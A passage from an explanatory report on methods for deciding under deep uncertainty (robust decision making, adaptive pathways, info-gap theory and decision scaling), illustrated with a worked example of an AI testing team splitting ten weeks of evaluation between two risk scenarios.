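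The spacing of the values has a similar effect. By using 10, 20, 40 and 80 for b, the team gives the range from 10 to 20 as much weight as the range from 40 to 80. With evenly spaced values of 20, 40, 60 and 80, the A-heavy plan would fail in 10 of the 16 futures instead of 7. Each way of selecting futures implies its own weights, and *Impact of scenario selection on robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) points out that there are many ways to select them.

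Mogensen and Thorstad trace the problem to the origin of the idea in 1972, when Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta proposed measuring robustness by the share of acceptable outcomes that a decision keeps within reach. The three acknowledged that this amounts to treating all outcomes as equally likely and scoring each one 1 if acceptable and 0 if not. Analysts who turned to RDM because they could not defend a set of probabilities may therefore end up using a particularly crude set.

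RDM's developers also allow analysts to count probability distributions instead of futures. A plan is then robust if its expected loss is acceptable under most of the distributions that the evidence does not rule out. But "most" again requires some way of weighting the distributions. The statistician L. J. Savage pointed out that anyone who assigns probabilities to probability distributions has in effect settled on a single distribution, the weighted average. For example, a team that gives equal weight to the two specialists' estimates for the pathogen scenario is in effect using their average.

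One reply draws on the philosopher James Joyce, who argues that when evidence is incomplete, the right opinion is itself imprecise. On this view, the set contains no true distribution for the team to identify, so a distribution's weight is not the probability that it is correct, just as a party's share of the seats in a parliament is not the probability that the party is right. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade, noting that writers on deep uncertainty often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct value exists. The reply also fails for the simpler and more common practice of counting futures, because exactly one future will come about, and they find the charge of hidden probabilities harder to evade there.

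A team can sometimes avoid the weights by checking which futures each plan fails in before counting them. The A-heavy and B-heavy plans both fail in all four futures where the even plan fails, so the even plan cannot be more likely to fail than either of them, whatever probabilities anyone gives the 16 futures. The result is almost as strong between the grid's values. Everywhere in the team's ranges, the A-heavy plan fails if the even plan does, but the B-heavy plan passes in a few futures where the even plan fails. When b is 80 and h is 2.2, for instance, the B-heavy plan loses 18.4 and the even plan loses 20.8.

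Choosing between the A-heavy and B-heavy plans requires only a fairly narrow judgement of likelihood. Both plans fail in the same four futures. The A-heavy plan also fails in three others, and the B-heavy plan in one other, where b is 20 and h is 8. The B-heavy plan is therefore less likely to fail unless that one future is more likely than the other three combined. Specialists can debate that comparison without first agreeing on 16 probabilities.

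### Why accept good enough?

RDM's developers usually recommend the plan that performs acceptably over the widest range of futures or probability distributions. Mogensen and Thorstad call this rule robust satisficing. In 2020 they judged the methods too new to have a track record in long-term policy, so they asked whether the rule makes sense in principle.

Its main appeal is that a plan can be ideal under a team's best-guess probabilities and disastrous under others that the evidence doesn't exclude. The philosopher John Broome takes the opposite view on climate policy, advising people to estimate the probabilities as well as they can and then maximise expected value. If the ten-week team did this and its best guess put nearly all the probability on the mildest future, it would choose the A-heavy plan to save 0.6 in that future. Most people would hesitate to do that when so little evidence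 supports the guess.

This is a reason to want a robust plan, but not by itself a reason to settle for one that is good enough, because a team could instead look for the plan that is best in the most futures. Writers on RDM often cite Herbert Simon's work on satisficing. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that Simon was explaining how people search through options that turn up one at a time. Someone who views one flat a day does well to decide in advance what is acceptable and take the first flat that qualifies, because further viewings take time. RDM also involves some searching, because analysts keep inventing new plans. But when they compare the plans side by side, they save nothing by ignoring which is better.

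A rule that accepts anything good enough can even permit a plan that is worse than another in every future. Suppose the team spends 7 weeks on A and 2 on B, and wastes the remaining week. This plan fails in the same 7 futures as the A-heavy plan, so both pass in the same share of futures, but it loses more in all 16. To avoid this, Mogensen and Thorstad treat robust satisficing as a necessary condition only. The team first finds the plans that pass in enough futures, then chooses among them on other grounds, and throws out any plan that another beats in every future.

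They also offer a more positive argument, which treats each probability distribution as a voter. Choosing the plan that is best under the most distributions resembles an ordinary election, in which each voter backs one candidate. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which voters may back every candidate they find acceptable. Ordinary elections suffer from vote-splitting. If 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with a subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone, the combined policy wins. But if the ballot lists two versions of the combined policy and its supporters divide evenly, the tax alone wins with 40% to 30% for each version.

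The same thing can happen with testing plans if each future counts as a vote for the plan with the lowest loss. Among the original three, the even plan has the lowest loss in 11 of the 16 futures. If the team adds two close variants, 6 weeks on A with 4 on B and 4 weeks on A with 6 on B, the even plan is best in only 4 futures. The 6-and-4 plan then leads with 5, although it fails in one more future than the even plan does. The even plan still passes in 12 of the 16 futures, however many variants the team adds. This stability is useful because a team can divide ten weeks in endless ways, so the number of variants it lists is largely arbitrary.

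Mogensen and Thorstad use the same argument against regret, which RDM's developers often prefer to a fixed threshold. Regret depends on which plans are on the list, so adding a plan that nobody would choose can change which plan is chosen. Suppose a contractor offers to test B twice as fast as the team can, but wants the whole ten-week budget. With A untested, the loss would be at least 24, so the contractor's plan fails in all 16 futures. But in the futures where b is 80 and h is 4 or 8, it would lose less than any other plan, which raises the other plans' regrets. The largest regrets become 31.6 for A-heavy, 18.0 for even, 13.9 for B-heavy and 20.0 for the contractor. A team that minimises its largest regret would then switch from the even plan to the B-heavy plan, even though it had rejected the contractor's offer.

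Lempert and colleagues defend regret by arguing that decision-makers want choices that will not look foolish in hindsight beside the alternatives. This matters to an evaluation team that has to answer to critics. But Mogensen and Thorstad think that stability should count for much more and that regret is a poor measure for catastrophes. If a runaway greenhouse effect that nobody could have prevented made the planet uninhabitable, every plan would have zero regret despite the catastrophe. The same would be true of a pandemic that no testing plan could have averted. For severe threat scenarios, a fixed threshold is the better starting point, and regret can help to choose between the plans that meet it across a wide enough range of futures.

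Mogensen and Thorstad leave one objection unanswered. They have shown that approval voting has advantages over ordinary elections, but another voting method, perhaps one that needs no threshold, might suit the problem better than robust satisficing does. Someone also has to set the threshold, and they found no guidance from RDM's developers on what counts as a small regret. The water agency could tie its limit to a budget, but an evaluation team has to decide how much harm from missed dangers is acceptable, and its critics may not accept the answer.

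### Plans that change along the way

The water agency avoided about three quarters of its original plan's failures just by letting that plan respond to events. To do this, a plan needs an observable sign, chosen in advance, that its assumptions are failing. This sign is called a signpost, and the agency's was the five-year average of its reserve.

Planners can find signposts through assumption-based planning, which RAND researchers set out in 1993. They first list a plan's assumptions and pick out the load-bearing ones, which would make the plan fail if they were false. For each of these, they look for a signpost, an early sign that the assumption is failing. They can also take *shaping actions*, which help keep the assumption true, and *hedging actions*, which prepare for it being false. In RDM, scenario discovery does part of this work by finding combinations of assumptions under which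 the plan fails.

The even plan fails when b is at least 40 and h is at least 4. No other division of the ten weeks would succeed in those cases. Even in the mildest of the four, where b is 40 and h is 4, the best possible split loses 20.1, just above the threshold. The team therefore needs to change something other than the split, for example by adding time.

Suppose its managers hold six extra weeks in reserve. The team starts with the even plan and spends its first week on B to see how quickly testing finds problems. If h looks to be 4 or more, the managers release all six weeks for B. This adaptive plan fails in only one future, where b is 80 and h is 8. A fixed plan with 5 weeks on A and 11 on B would do equally well, but it would use the extra weeks in all 16 futures, while the adaptive plan uses them in only 8. In four of those 8 futures the extra weeks are unnecessary, because the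 signpost measures how hard B is to test but not how harmful it is.

The plan depends on an accurate signpost. If the first week suggested that h was 2 when it was really 4, the reserve would go unused and the plan would fail in three futures instead of one. The plan also depends on people carrying it out as agreed. In a simulation, the water agency invests as soon as its reserve drops below the set level, but a real agency might wait for one more wet winter, and real managers might give the six weeks to another project.

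Early decisions can also close off later ones. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta defined robustness as the share of acceptable long-run plans that remain possible after a first decision. A team that spends its first two weeks on B can still carry out any of the three original plans, but if it spends its first six weeks on A, it can only finish the A-heavy plan and will have made that choice before learning anything about B.

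Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues extended this idea to long sequences of decisions in a method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. For each possible action, planners identify a tipping point, the conditions under which the action would stop meeting their goals. They then draw a diagram like a metro map, on which each action is a line that ends at its tipping point and the interchanges show which actions remain available. A town on a river might raise its dikes now and switch to widening the river once floods exceed what the dikes can hold. The map would show that this route works only if nobody builds on the floodplain in the meantime, so the town should protect that land today, even if it may not need it for decades.

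*Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* groups pathways with RDM, info-gap theory and decision scaling, which all use exploratory models to design robust and adaptive plans. It notes that planners have applied them mostly to water. Planners managing a river have years to watch for a tipping point, but the range for the ARC-AGI-3 score went out of date within six months. An AI testing team would therefore have to check its signposts far more often than the water agency's five-year average would suggest.

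## Info-gap theory: how wrong an estimate can be before a plan fails

The ten-week team had to pick an upper limit for b, the harm from scenario B if testing misses it, and could not really defend the 80 it chose. Info-gap theory needs no such limit. Analysts start from their best estimate, let the possible error grow, and note the error at which each plan first fails. They prefer the plan that withstands the largest error. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed the method from earlier work on the reliability of mechanical structures, according to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*. The "info-gap" is the difference between what people know and what they would need to know to decide with full competence.

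### From a loaded beam to a testing plan

*Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness* (Ben-Haim, 2020) begins with a beam supported at both ends. The engineer has an estimate of the load on each metre but doesn't know how far the real load may differ from it. The beam fails if the bending moment, a measure of how strongly the load bends it, exceeds a critical value. For an error of any given size, the worst case is a load that exceeds the estimate by that amount along the whole beam. The engineer therefore finds the error at which this worst case would just make the beam fail, which is 8M/L² − φ, where M is the critical moment, L the length and φ the estimated load. A four-metre beam with a critical moment of 3,000 newton-metres and an estimated load of 1,000 newtons per metre can take another 500 newtons per metre. The engineer can calculate this without knowing the probability of any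 load or the heaviest load possible.

In the general method, the *horizon of uncertainty*, α, measures how far the truth may lie from the estimate. Each value of α has its own set of futures, U(α). The set U(0) contains only the estimate, and the set for each larger α contains all the smaller sets. Nobody knows how large the real error is, so α has no upper limit.

If L(p, f) is again a plan's loss in a given future, and T is the largest loss the team will tolerate, the plan's robustness is:

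α̂(p, T) = the largest α for which [the maximum of L(p, f) over all f in U(α)] ≤ T

In words, it is the largest error at which even the worst future in the set is still tolerable.

Suppose the ten-week team is sure that h, the number of weeks of testing needed to halve the harm from B, is 4, but has only a rough estimate of 10 for b. Let α be the largest fractional error allowed in that estimate, so that U(α) contains every nonnegative b from 10(1 − α) to 10(1 + α). An α of 0.5 allows anything from 5 to 15, and an α of 2 allows anything from 0 to 30.

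Loss rises with b, so the worst future in each set is the one with the highest b. The even plan's worst loss is 4.24 + 0.42 × 10(1 + α). It reaches the failure threshold of 20 when b is about 37.5, or 3.75 times the estimate, so the plan's robustness is 2.75. The A-heavy plan fails when b exceeds 26.2 and the B-heavy plan when b exceeds 32, so their robustness is 1.62 and 2.20. At this threshold, the even plan tolerates the largest error in the estimate.

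### How much loss the team will tolerate

The scores change with the tolerable loss, and so does the ranking.

| Tolerable loss | A-heavy | Even | B-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.91 | 1.56 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 1.62 | 2.75 | 2.20 |
| 30 | 3.03 | 5.13 | 6.20 |

Every plan becomes less robust as the team demands a lower loss. Ben-Haim notes that people sometimes call this the pessimist's theorem. He also points out that a plan has zero robustness when the team demands the loss predicted from its estimate. The B-heavy plan should lose 14.5 if b is 10, so a team that will accept no loss above 14.5 has no protection if b turns out even slightly higher.

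The even plan can withstand a larger rise in b than the B-heavy plan if the tolerable loss is below about 23.4, and the ranking reverses above that. The even plan starts with a much lower predicted loss, 8.4 against 14.5, but each extra unit of b adds 0.42 to its loss and only 0.25 to that of the B-heavy plan. If the team can tolerate very little loss, scenario A takes up most of the B-heavy plan's allowance before b rises at all. If the team can tolerate more, the B-heavy plan's slower rise matters more than its higher starting loss.

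In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim (2012) concludes from reversals like this one that, in general, the right choice depends on what the decision-maker needs. Someone choosing between a familiar technology and a promising but poorly understood one should keep the familiar one if it reliably does the job and switch if it clearly doesn't, so no rule such as "always try to improve" works in both cases.

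This is awkward for a team whose threshold is a rough judgement. Raising the threshold from 22 to 24 is enough to switch the choice from the even plan to the B-heavy plan. However, the managers only have to say whether they could accept a loss above 23.4, rather than name an exact figure.

### Favourable surprises

An estimate can also be wrong in a helpful direction. Ben-Haim's second function, opportuneness, is the smallest error that would make a much better result than expected possible. If W is a loss low enough to count as a windfall, then:

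β̂(p, W) = the smallest α for which [the minimum of L(p, f) over all f in U(α)] ≤ W

A low opportuneness score is good, because it means that a small surprise would be enough to make a windfall possible. Unlike robustness, which guarantees a tolerable result, opportuneness doesn't guarantee the windfall. If the team counts a loss of 6 as a windfall, the A-heavy plan scores 0.36 and the even plan 0.58. The B-heavy plan can never reach a loss that low, since it leaves a loss of 12 from scenario A alone.

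Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to break ties between equally robust plans, or giving up a little robustness for a much better chance of a windfall. He adds that analysts in health and technological safety mostly care about robustness. An AI testing team is in the same position, and would be unlikely to pick the A-heavy plan just because the pathogen might be less dangerous than feared.

### Saving the Sumatran rhino

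By the mid-1980s the Sumatran rhinoceros survived only in a few small populations. In 1987 Maguire and colleagues used a decision tree to compare ways of saving it, and captive breeding had the highest expected value. When conservationists tried captive breeding, the rhino's numbers did not rise, and capturing wild animals substantially harmed at least some populations.

In *Robust Decision-Making under Severe Uncertainty for Conservation Management*, Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2005) used info-gap theory to reanalyse a simplified version of the choice. They considered three options and four threats, and assigned each combination a chance that the rhinos would survive for 30 years. They chose the numbers themselves, partly from the literature, to illustrate the method.

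| Threat | Probability | Move animals | New reserve | Captive breeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poaching | 10% | 30% | 25% | 90% |
| Loss of habitat | 30% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Demographic accidents | 50% | 5% | 9% | 1% |
| Disease | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Expected survival | | 9.5% | 14% | 19.5% |

Captive breeding has the highest expected survival, but nearly half of its score comes from its performance against poaching, which has only a 10% probability. It does almost nothing about demographic accidents (such as a run of chance deaths in a tiny population), which have a 50% probability.

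Regan and colleagues then let every number in the table err by up to the same fraction α, while keeping the four threat probabilities adding up to 1. In their graph, the new reserve overtakes captive breeding when α reaches about 0.15, and captive breeding becomes the worst of the three options when α exceeds 0.4. Managers who insist on a survival chance of at least 12% should choose captive breeding, though its robustness is low, while those who would accept 7% should choose the reserve.

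However, the graph does not match the table. Putting the table's numbers into the paper's equations gives crossings at about 0.41 and 0.71. The options still overtake each other in the same order, but captive breeding leads over a much wider range. At a required survival chance of 7%, the reserve and captive breeding have nearly the same robustness, about 0.41.

The reanalysis also does not prove that better treatment of uncertainty would have saved any rhinos. Regan and colleagues list five possible reasons for the failure. One is that the numbers were wrong, and another is that they were right and the failure was bad luck.

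### Searching around a poor estimate

Info-gap theory's most persistent critic is Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, Sniedovich (2007) argues that an estimate made under severe uncertainty is probably far off, so it makes no sense to test a plan only near that estimate. He adds that if the estimate is good enough to justify testing only near it, the uncertainty is not severe.

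He also proves that a plan's robustness does not depend on how wide the full range of possibilities is, as long as the range extends a little beyond the point of failure. The even plan scores 2.75 whether b could reach 80 or 1,000. Ben-Haim sees this as the method's attraction, because the team does not have to defend a limit. Sniedovich concludes that the method ignores how severe the uncertainty is.

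His own example is an investor who divides a budget between two securities and needs a return of at least 10 per unit invested. If the investor estimates the returns at 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put 60% into the first security. If both estimates are 20, an even split is most robust. For other pairs of estimates that add up to 30, the most robust share for the first security can be anywhere from nothing to the whole budget.

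In the ten-week example, if h is fixed at 4 and only b is uncertain, a new estimate of b changes the scores but not the ranking. Whatever the estimate, the A-heavy plan fails when b passes 26.2, the even plan when it passes 37.5 and the B-heavy plan when it passes 32. Each plan's robustness is its breaking point divided by the estimate, minus 1. Raising the estimate from 10 to 20 lowers the scores to 0.31 for A-heavy, 0.87 for even and 0.60 for B-heavy.

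But the ranking depends on the value the team fixed for h. If h is 2, the breaking points become 37, 89 and 128, and the B-heavy plan is the most robust. The team should therefore treat h as uncertain too. Suppose the estimates of both factors can be off by up to the same fraction α, and the team can tolerate a loss of 20.

| Estimate | A-heavy | Even | B-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 10, h = 4 | 1.17 | 1.30 | 0.76 |
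| b = 40, h = 1 | 0.32 | 1.08 | 1.28 |

Two specialists using the same method and the same threshold would now choose different plans if their estimates differed. One who thinks B is mild but slow to test would choose the even plan, and one who thinks it is severe but quick to test would choose the B-heavy plan.

The reason is that the worst future in each set has the highest b and the highest h. Both rise in proportion as α grows, so the ratio of b to h stays the same as in the estimate. The first specialist's search reaches futures where testing B is so slow that extra weeks achieve little, and the B-heavy plan neglects A for little gain. The second specialist's search reaches futures where extra weeks on B prevent a great deal of harm. The more robust plan changes where b is about 16 times h, so two specialists with very different estimates will agree on which of these two plans is more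 robust if both put the ratio on the same side of 16. Sniedovich's criticism is correct here, but the team can check how much it matters by repeating the calculation from other estimates.

Even with a single uncertain factor, the search can mislead if losses do not rise steadily. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009), from Sniedovich's website, describes two decisions. The first fails to meet the requirement fairly close to the estimate but meets it over most of the full range. The second meets the requirement until slightly further from the estimate, then fails everywhere beyond that. Info-gap theory ranks the second as more robust, but counting the futures in which each decision meets the requirement, as analysts often do in robust decision making, would favour the first.

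### Replies from Ben-Haim and Burgman

In a further attack, Sniedovich (2012) called info-gap theory an incautious approach to severe uncertainty. Ben-Haim replied the same year that every method starts from the analyst's models, and that this does not make info-gap theory local. The analyst can trust a plan only near the estimate if its robustness is small, but over a wide area if its robustness is large. The analyst judges whether a given robustness score counts as large.

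He also argues that the most robust plan is often the one most likely to succeed, even though it is chosen without using probabilities. This holds in the ten-week example when only b is uncertain, because the even plan passes in every future where either of the other plans passes. When both factors are uncertain, the even plan and the B-heavy plan each pass in some futures where the other fails, so the more robust of the two may not be the more likely to succeed. Ben-Haim accepts that the most robust plan is not always the most likely to succeed.

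As further evidence, he cites research suggesting that foraging animals and financial investors behave in line with info-gap theory, even though competition should weed out those who bet badly. But animals and investors make the same kinds of bet repeatedly and soon learn the results, whereas a team looking for an unprecedented danger has no such history to learn from.

Mark Burgman, an Australian ecologist and one of Regan's co-authors on the rhino paper, defended the method on practical grounds in 2008. He wrote that somebody eventually has to buy the land for a reserve or build the fence, and by then people want to know how far off the estimate behind that decision can be before the result is unacceptable. In *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2008), Sniedovich replies that ecologists had been using the method for a more ambitious purpose,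 choosing among options under severe uncertainty, as the rhino paper does. The use Burgman describes still suits an AI testing team that has already settled on a plan for other reasons and wants to know which estimate to worry about.

### Is it Wald's maximin?

Ben-Haim's books present info-gap theory as radically different from earlier theories of decision. Sniedovich's other main criticism is that info-gap theory is a version of the best-known of those theories, the maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1945. When outcomes are losses, the rule is to choose the plan with the smallest worst-case loss.

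Sniedovich's proof turns info-gap theory into a game. The team chooses a plan p and also claims a level of error α that the plan can survive. Nature, playing as an opponent, then picks the worst future in U(α). The team scores α if the loss is tolerable and 0 if it is not. The team's best result in this game is:

max over p and α of [min over f in U(α) of α × s(p, f)], where s(p, f) is 1 if L(p, f) ≤ T and 0 otherwise

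If b is the only uncertain factor and the threshold is 20, a team that picks the even plan can safely claim 2.75. Nature's best reply is then a b of 37.5, which brings the loss to exactly 20. If the team claims 3, nature picks a b of 40, the loss is 21.1, and the team scores nothing. The highest safe claim for each plan is its robustness, so a team that plays well chooses the plan that info-gap theory recommends. In *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, Sniedovich adds that the robustness function is equivalent to the "radius of stability", which mathematicians were already using around 1960 to study small disturbances.

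Ben-Haim responds that the two methods answer different questions. Ordinary worst-case analysis shows how bad things can get, which requires the analyst to know the limits of what is possible. Info-gap theory shows how wrong a model can be before the result becomes unacceptable. In a passage from his 2006 book, reproduced in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), he concedes only that the method pushes bad events as far from the estimate as possible, which he says is the closest it comes to a worst-case rule.

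The proof is sound and refutes the claim that info-gap theory is radically new. But the maximin rule it describes is not the one most people have in mind, and can lead to a different choice. If h is 4 and b can go up to 80, the B-heavy plan has the smallest worst-case loss, 32.0 against 37.9 for the even plan, but info-gap theory with a threshold of 20 favours the even plan. The shared mathematics does give info-gap theory one of the weaknesses of worst-case ranking. Only the worst future in each set counts, so a plan gets no credit for doing well in the others.

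### The review by Hayes and colleagues

Keith Hayes, a risk researcher at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, assessed the method in 2011 for a national centre that had helped to promote it. Extracts appear in *The CSIRO Report (Keith Hayes, 2011)*, a commentary by Sniedovich. Hayes thought the method's greatest strength was that it puts uncertainty at the forefront of decisions. But small changes in the initial estimate could change its recommendation, and if two equally credible experts have different best estimates, it may not identify a best course of action. Hayes also saw some value in cases where two plans' robustness curves cross at a low level of robustness, because this shows that people do not yet know enough to choose reliably.

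Hayes, Barry and colleagues expanded this into a journal article, *Severe Uncertainty and Info-Gap Decision Theory* (2013), which Sniedovich quotes in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*. They advise ecologists not to use the method by default, and raise four concerns: its sensitivity to the initial estimate, its local search, the arbitrary way analysts define error, and the informal judgements of plausibility analysts bring in. They want anyone who uses the method to explain why it should give useful answers in their case. The 2019 handbook *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* still includes info-gap theory among its five approaches to planning.

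The third concern is that the definition of α, which looks like a technical detail, can change which plan is more robust. Suppose the ten-week team estimates b at 20 and h at 2, and can tolerate a loss of 20. If both factors can err by the same fraction, the even plan is more robust than the B-heavy plan, by 0.93 to 0.83. If the team instead thinks that b could be off by four times as large a fraction as h, and measures α by the error in b, the B-heavy plan is more robust, by 1.75 to 1.67. The ranking reverses, with the same estimates and tolerable loss, because the team changed its opinion about how wrong one guess could be relative to the other, and it may have little evidence for that opinion.

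Whether a robustness score is high enough depends on how large an error is plausible. When b is the only uncertain factor and the estimate is 10, the even plan's robustness of 2.75 means it survives if the harm is up to 3.75 times as large as expected. That would be reassuring if the specialists' estimates of b differed by a factor of two. But if they differ by a factor of a hundred, as the two estimates of the pathogen's likelihood did, and the team has started from the lower one, the higher one corresponds to an α of 99. None of the three plans would survive an error close to that size.

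## Decision scaling: mapping failure first, asking about likelihood afterwards

Info-gap theory needs a best estimate to start from, and a poor estimate can change which plan looks most robust. In decision scaling, analysts first test a plan over a very wide range of conditions and find the boundary between those in which it succeeds and those in which it fails. They estimate how likely the failure conditions are only after that. *Decision scaling* (Brown, Ghile and colleagues, 2012) presented the method to water planners, who had plenty of climate projections but few good ways to use them in decisions.

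### The trouble with starting from projections

A climate projection is a computer simulation of the future climate under an assumed path of greenhouse gas emissions. Analysts usually begin with a set of projections, correct their known biases, translate them to the scale of a river basin and run the results through models of rivers and reservoirs. A planner may then find that no action is needed under one projection and very costly construction is needed under another.

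Adding more projections doesn't fully solve the problem, because the spread of climate models gives only a lower bound on the true range of uncertainty. A reservoir may be vulnerable to a drought that none of the models projects. Brown and colleagues therefore ask whether the climate that favours one decision is more or less likely than the climate that favours another. Climate science has a better chance of answering this question than of predicting the future climate, because the question is much coarser.

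An AI testing team that begins by surveying experts about future capabilities follows the conventional order. It may collect widely differing forecasts before it knows which differences matter to its plan.

### A reservoir system based on Boston's

Brown and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simplified version of the reservoirs that supply Boston. They first set a failure threshold, under which action is justified if the system delivers all the water demanded less than 95% of the time. They chose 95% because it is a typical planning target, but in a real study the people who run and depend on the system would choose the figure.

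The analysts then ran the stress test. They simulated 50,000 years of water flowing into the reservoirs, split the record into 50-year periods and calculated the reliability of supply in each. The average annual inflow explained 98% of the variation in reliability, so they could ignore most of the detail in the weather and write a simple formula, which they call a climate response function, that converts a change in average temperature and rainfall directly into a level of reliability. At this stage they included every remotely plausible climate, however unlikely it seemed.

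They then drew the line where reliability falls to 95%. Reliability was below 95% in climates that were much warmer but only slightly wetter, where the extra rain did not make up for greater evaporation.

They brought in 39 climate projections only at this point, counting each as equally likely. In all four periods they examined between 2000 and 2100, the chance of landing on the bad side was below 15%, which favoured taking no action. The hottest projections stayed on the good side, and the failures came from projections with moderately high warming and little change in rainfall. An analyst who tested only the hottest projections, assuming they were the worst cases, would have missed the failures.

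One projection fell far below the threshold. Brown and colleagues advise planners to watch for signs of that climate even after deciding not to act, because unlikely conditions can still occur.

Brown and colleagues call figures such as the 15% subjective and use them only to show which risks deserve more attention. To measure the probability, analysts would need to know how often such projections come true, and nobody can yet check a projection for 2075. Counting projections equally can also mislead, because climate models often share computer code and tend to make the same errors. In a later study of Colorado Springs' water supply, the chance of failure was practically zero when analysts treated the models as independent, but 0.7% when they allowed for shared code. Even 0.7% mattered, because the city considered any forced cut to indoor water use unacceptable.

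### The Iowa River

The same approach can compare several plans and several measures of success. Poff, Brown and colleagues (2015) applied it to a hypothetical case in *Sustainable water management under future uncertainty with eco-engineering decision scaling*, using real data on Coralville Dam and its river. The dam protects Iowa City and the farmland downstream from floods, but several severe floods since 1990 had forced unscheduled releases over the spillway.

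A plan had to meet three conditions:

- Average annual flood costs could be at most 1.5 times their 1959–2010 level.
- The area of floodplain under water for at least seven days in a row had to match its historical average, because fish and riverside plants depend on such floods.
- The river's flow could fall from one day to the next at most 30% faster than it would naturally.

The analysts tested four options under a wide range of climates: making no changes, raising the levees, changing the rules for releasing water from the dam, and doing both. Raising the levees greatly reduced the range of climates in which flood costs were too high, but did not help the floodplain. New release rules helped the floodplain in all but the driest and least variable climates, but barely changed which climates made flood costs too high. Doing both kept flood costs acceptable and helped the floodplain over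 the widest range of climates.

None of the options improved the third condition, which failed in much of the range. The combined plan still did best when the analysts included that condition, but a planner who cared about sudden drops in flow would have to devise another option.

Poff and colleagues compared the acceptable areas by eye. Like counting futures, this treats every part of the map as equally likely. They partly corrected for this by plotting climate projections for 2050 on the map, and these also favoured the combined plan. But in a drier and less variable climate, the levees would be a poor investment. New release rules probably cost less and are easier to reverse, so they suggest the river's managers could start with those and build the levees if conditions worsen.

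### Choosing thresholds with the people affected

In both of these studies the analysts chose the thresholds themselves. Brown's *Decision-scaling for Robust Planning and Policy under Climate Uncertainty* describes a case in which the people affected had to choose them. In 2010, representatives of the countries that share the Niger River met in Burkina Faso to discuss a programme of dams and irrigation. They found it meaningless to name an acceptable number of kilowatt-hours or irrigated hectares, but they agreed that performance 20% or more below what they expected in the current climate was unacceptable. Analysts then applied 38 projections and found that most of the programme's goals faced only a small risk, though the flows needed to sustain the natural river faced a greater one.

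Managers of an AI testing team may have the same difficulty with a failure threshold of 20 units of harm. They might find it easier to say how much worse than last year's result they would tolerate.

Decision scaling has also contributed to policy. The United States and Canada jointly control how much water leaves Lake Superior, and the International Upper Great Lakes Study's *Lake Superior Regulation* (2012) reviewed the rules. Its experts developed more than 100 alternative plans, narrowed them to four and chose the one that did at least as well as the others whatever the future water supply. Brown reports that analysts tested over 16,000 climate futures for the work. The new plan came fully into force in January 2015, according to the International Joint Commission's *Lake Superior Regulation Plan 2012*. The study expected its benefits for shipping, hydroelectricity and coastal property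 to be modest.

Brown and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that their reservoir example did not show whether the method could handle large systems with many measures of performance. Two years later, *Linking climate projections to performance* (2014) reported applying the method successfully to a large, complex water system in Australia.

### The even plan's boundary

The ten-week team can draw its boundary exactly, because its model is a single formula. The even plan leaves a loss of 4.24 from scenario A, so B can add at most 15.76 before the total passes the failure threshold of 20. The plan therefore fails when:

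b > 15.76 × 2^(5/h)

b is again the harm from B if the team misses it, and h is the number of weeks of testing needed to halve that harm. The table gives the largest b at which each plan still works.

| h | A-heavy (8 and 2) | Even (5 and 5) | B-heavy (2 and 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 504 | 2,048 |
| 2 | 37 | 89 | 128 |
| 4 | 26 | 37 | 32 |
| 8 | 22 | 24 | 16 |

PRIM described the even plan's failures as a box in which b is at least 40 and h at least 4. The real boundary is a curve, which shows how much the tolerable harm depends on the speed of testing. If h is 1, the even plan can withstand a harm of 504, well above the team's original upper limit of 80. If h is 8, the plan fails at 24. A team with ten uncertain factors could not draw such a curve on paper and would need scenario discovery or a series of two-factor maps.

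The team can also use the boundary to decide what to ask its specialists. It needs to know how likely b and h are to fall above the curve, rather than their full probability distribution, and only if the answer could change the plan. The table shows that the A-heavy plan fails wherever the even plan does, so the team can compare those two plans without an estimate.

Choosing between the even and B-heavy plans is harder because their boundaries cross where h is about 3.1. When h is 2.5 and b is between about 63 and 74, the B-heavy plan passes and the even plan fails. When h is 8 and b is between 16 and 24, the even plan passes and the B-heavy plan fails. The specialists have to judge whether B is more likely to be severe and fairly quick to test or milder and slow to test.

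### How likely trouble must be to change the choice

A plan that fails less often can still have a higher expected loss if it does slightly worse in the most likely futures. The team can check this by finding the break-even probability, at which the two plans have the same expected loss.

Suppose the team considers only two futures. In the mild one, b is 10 and h is 1. In the severe one, b is 80 and h is 4. The A-heavy plan loses 4.0 in the mild future and 58.1 in the severe one, while the even plan loses 4.6 and 37.9. By choosing the even plan, the team gives up 0.56 in the mild future to save 20.2 in the severe one. If p is the probability of the severe future, the even plan has the lower expected loss when:

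p × 20.2 > (1 − p) × 0.56

This is true when p is above about 2.7%. The B-heavy plan has a lower expected loss than the even plan only when p is above about 56%. Two experts who put the severe future at 5% and 40% should therefore both prefer the even plan, even though their estimates differ by a factor of eight.

The result depends on which two futures the team picks. If b is 40 instead of 80 in the severe future, the even plan saves only 8.7 there and the break-even probability rises to 6.0%. The expert who says 5% would then choose the A-heavy plan. A team that reports a break-even probability should therefore calculate it for several pairs of futures.

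It can also look for a result that covers all 16 futures. The A-heavy plan does better than the even plan by at most 0.82, and it does worse by at least 4.96 whenever b is 40 or 80. If the chance that b is 40 or 80 is above about 14%, the even plan has the lower expected loss, however the specialists spread the probability within each group of futures. An expert who puts that chance at 40% doesn't need to estimate anything else, but one who puts it at 5% has to say more about which futures are likely.

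### Whether priorities need likelihood estimates

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs. They want developers to map each path from a hazard to a harm and then estimate its likelihood and severity.

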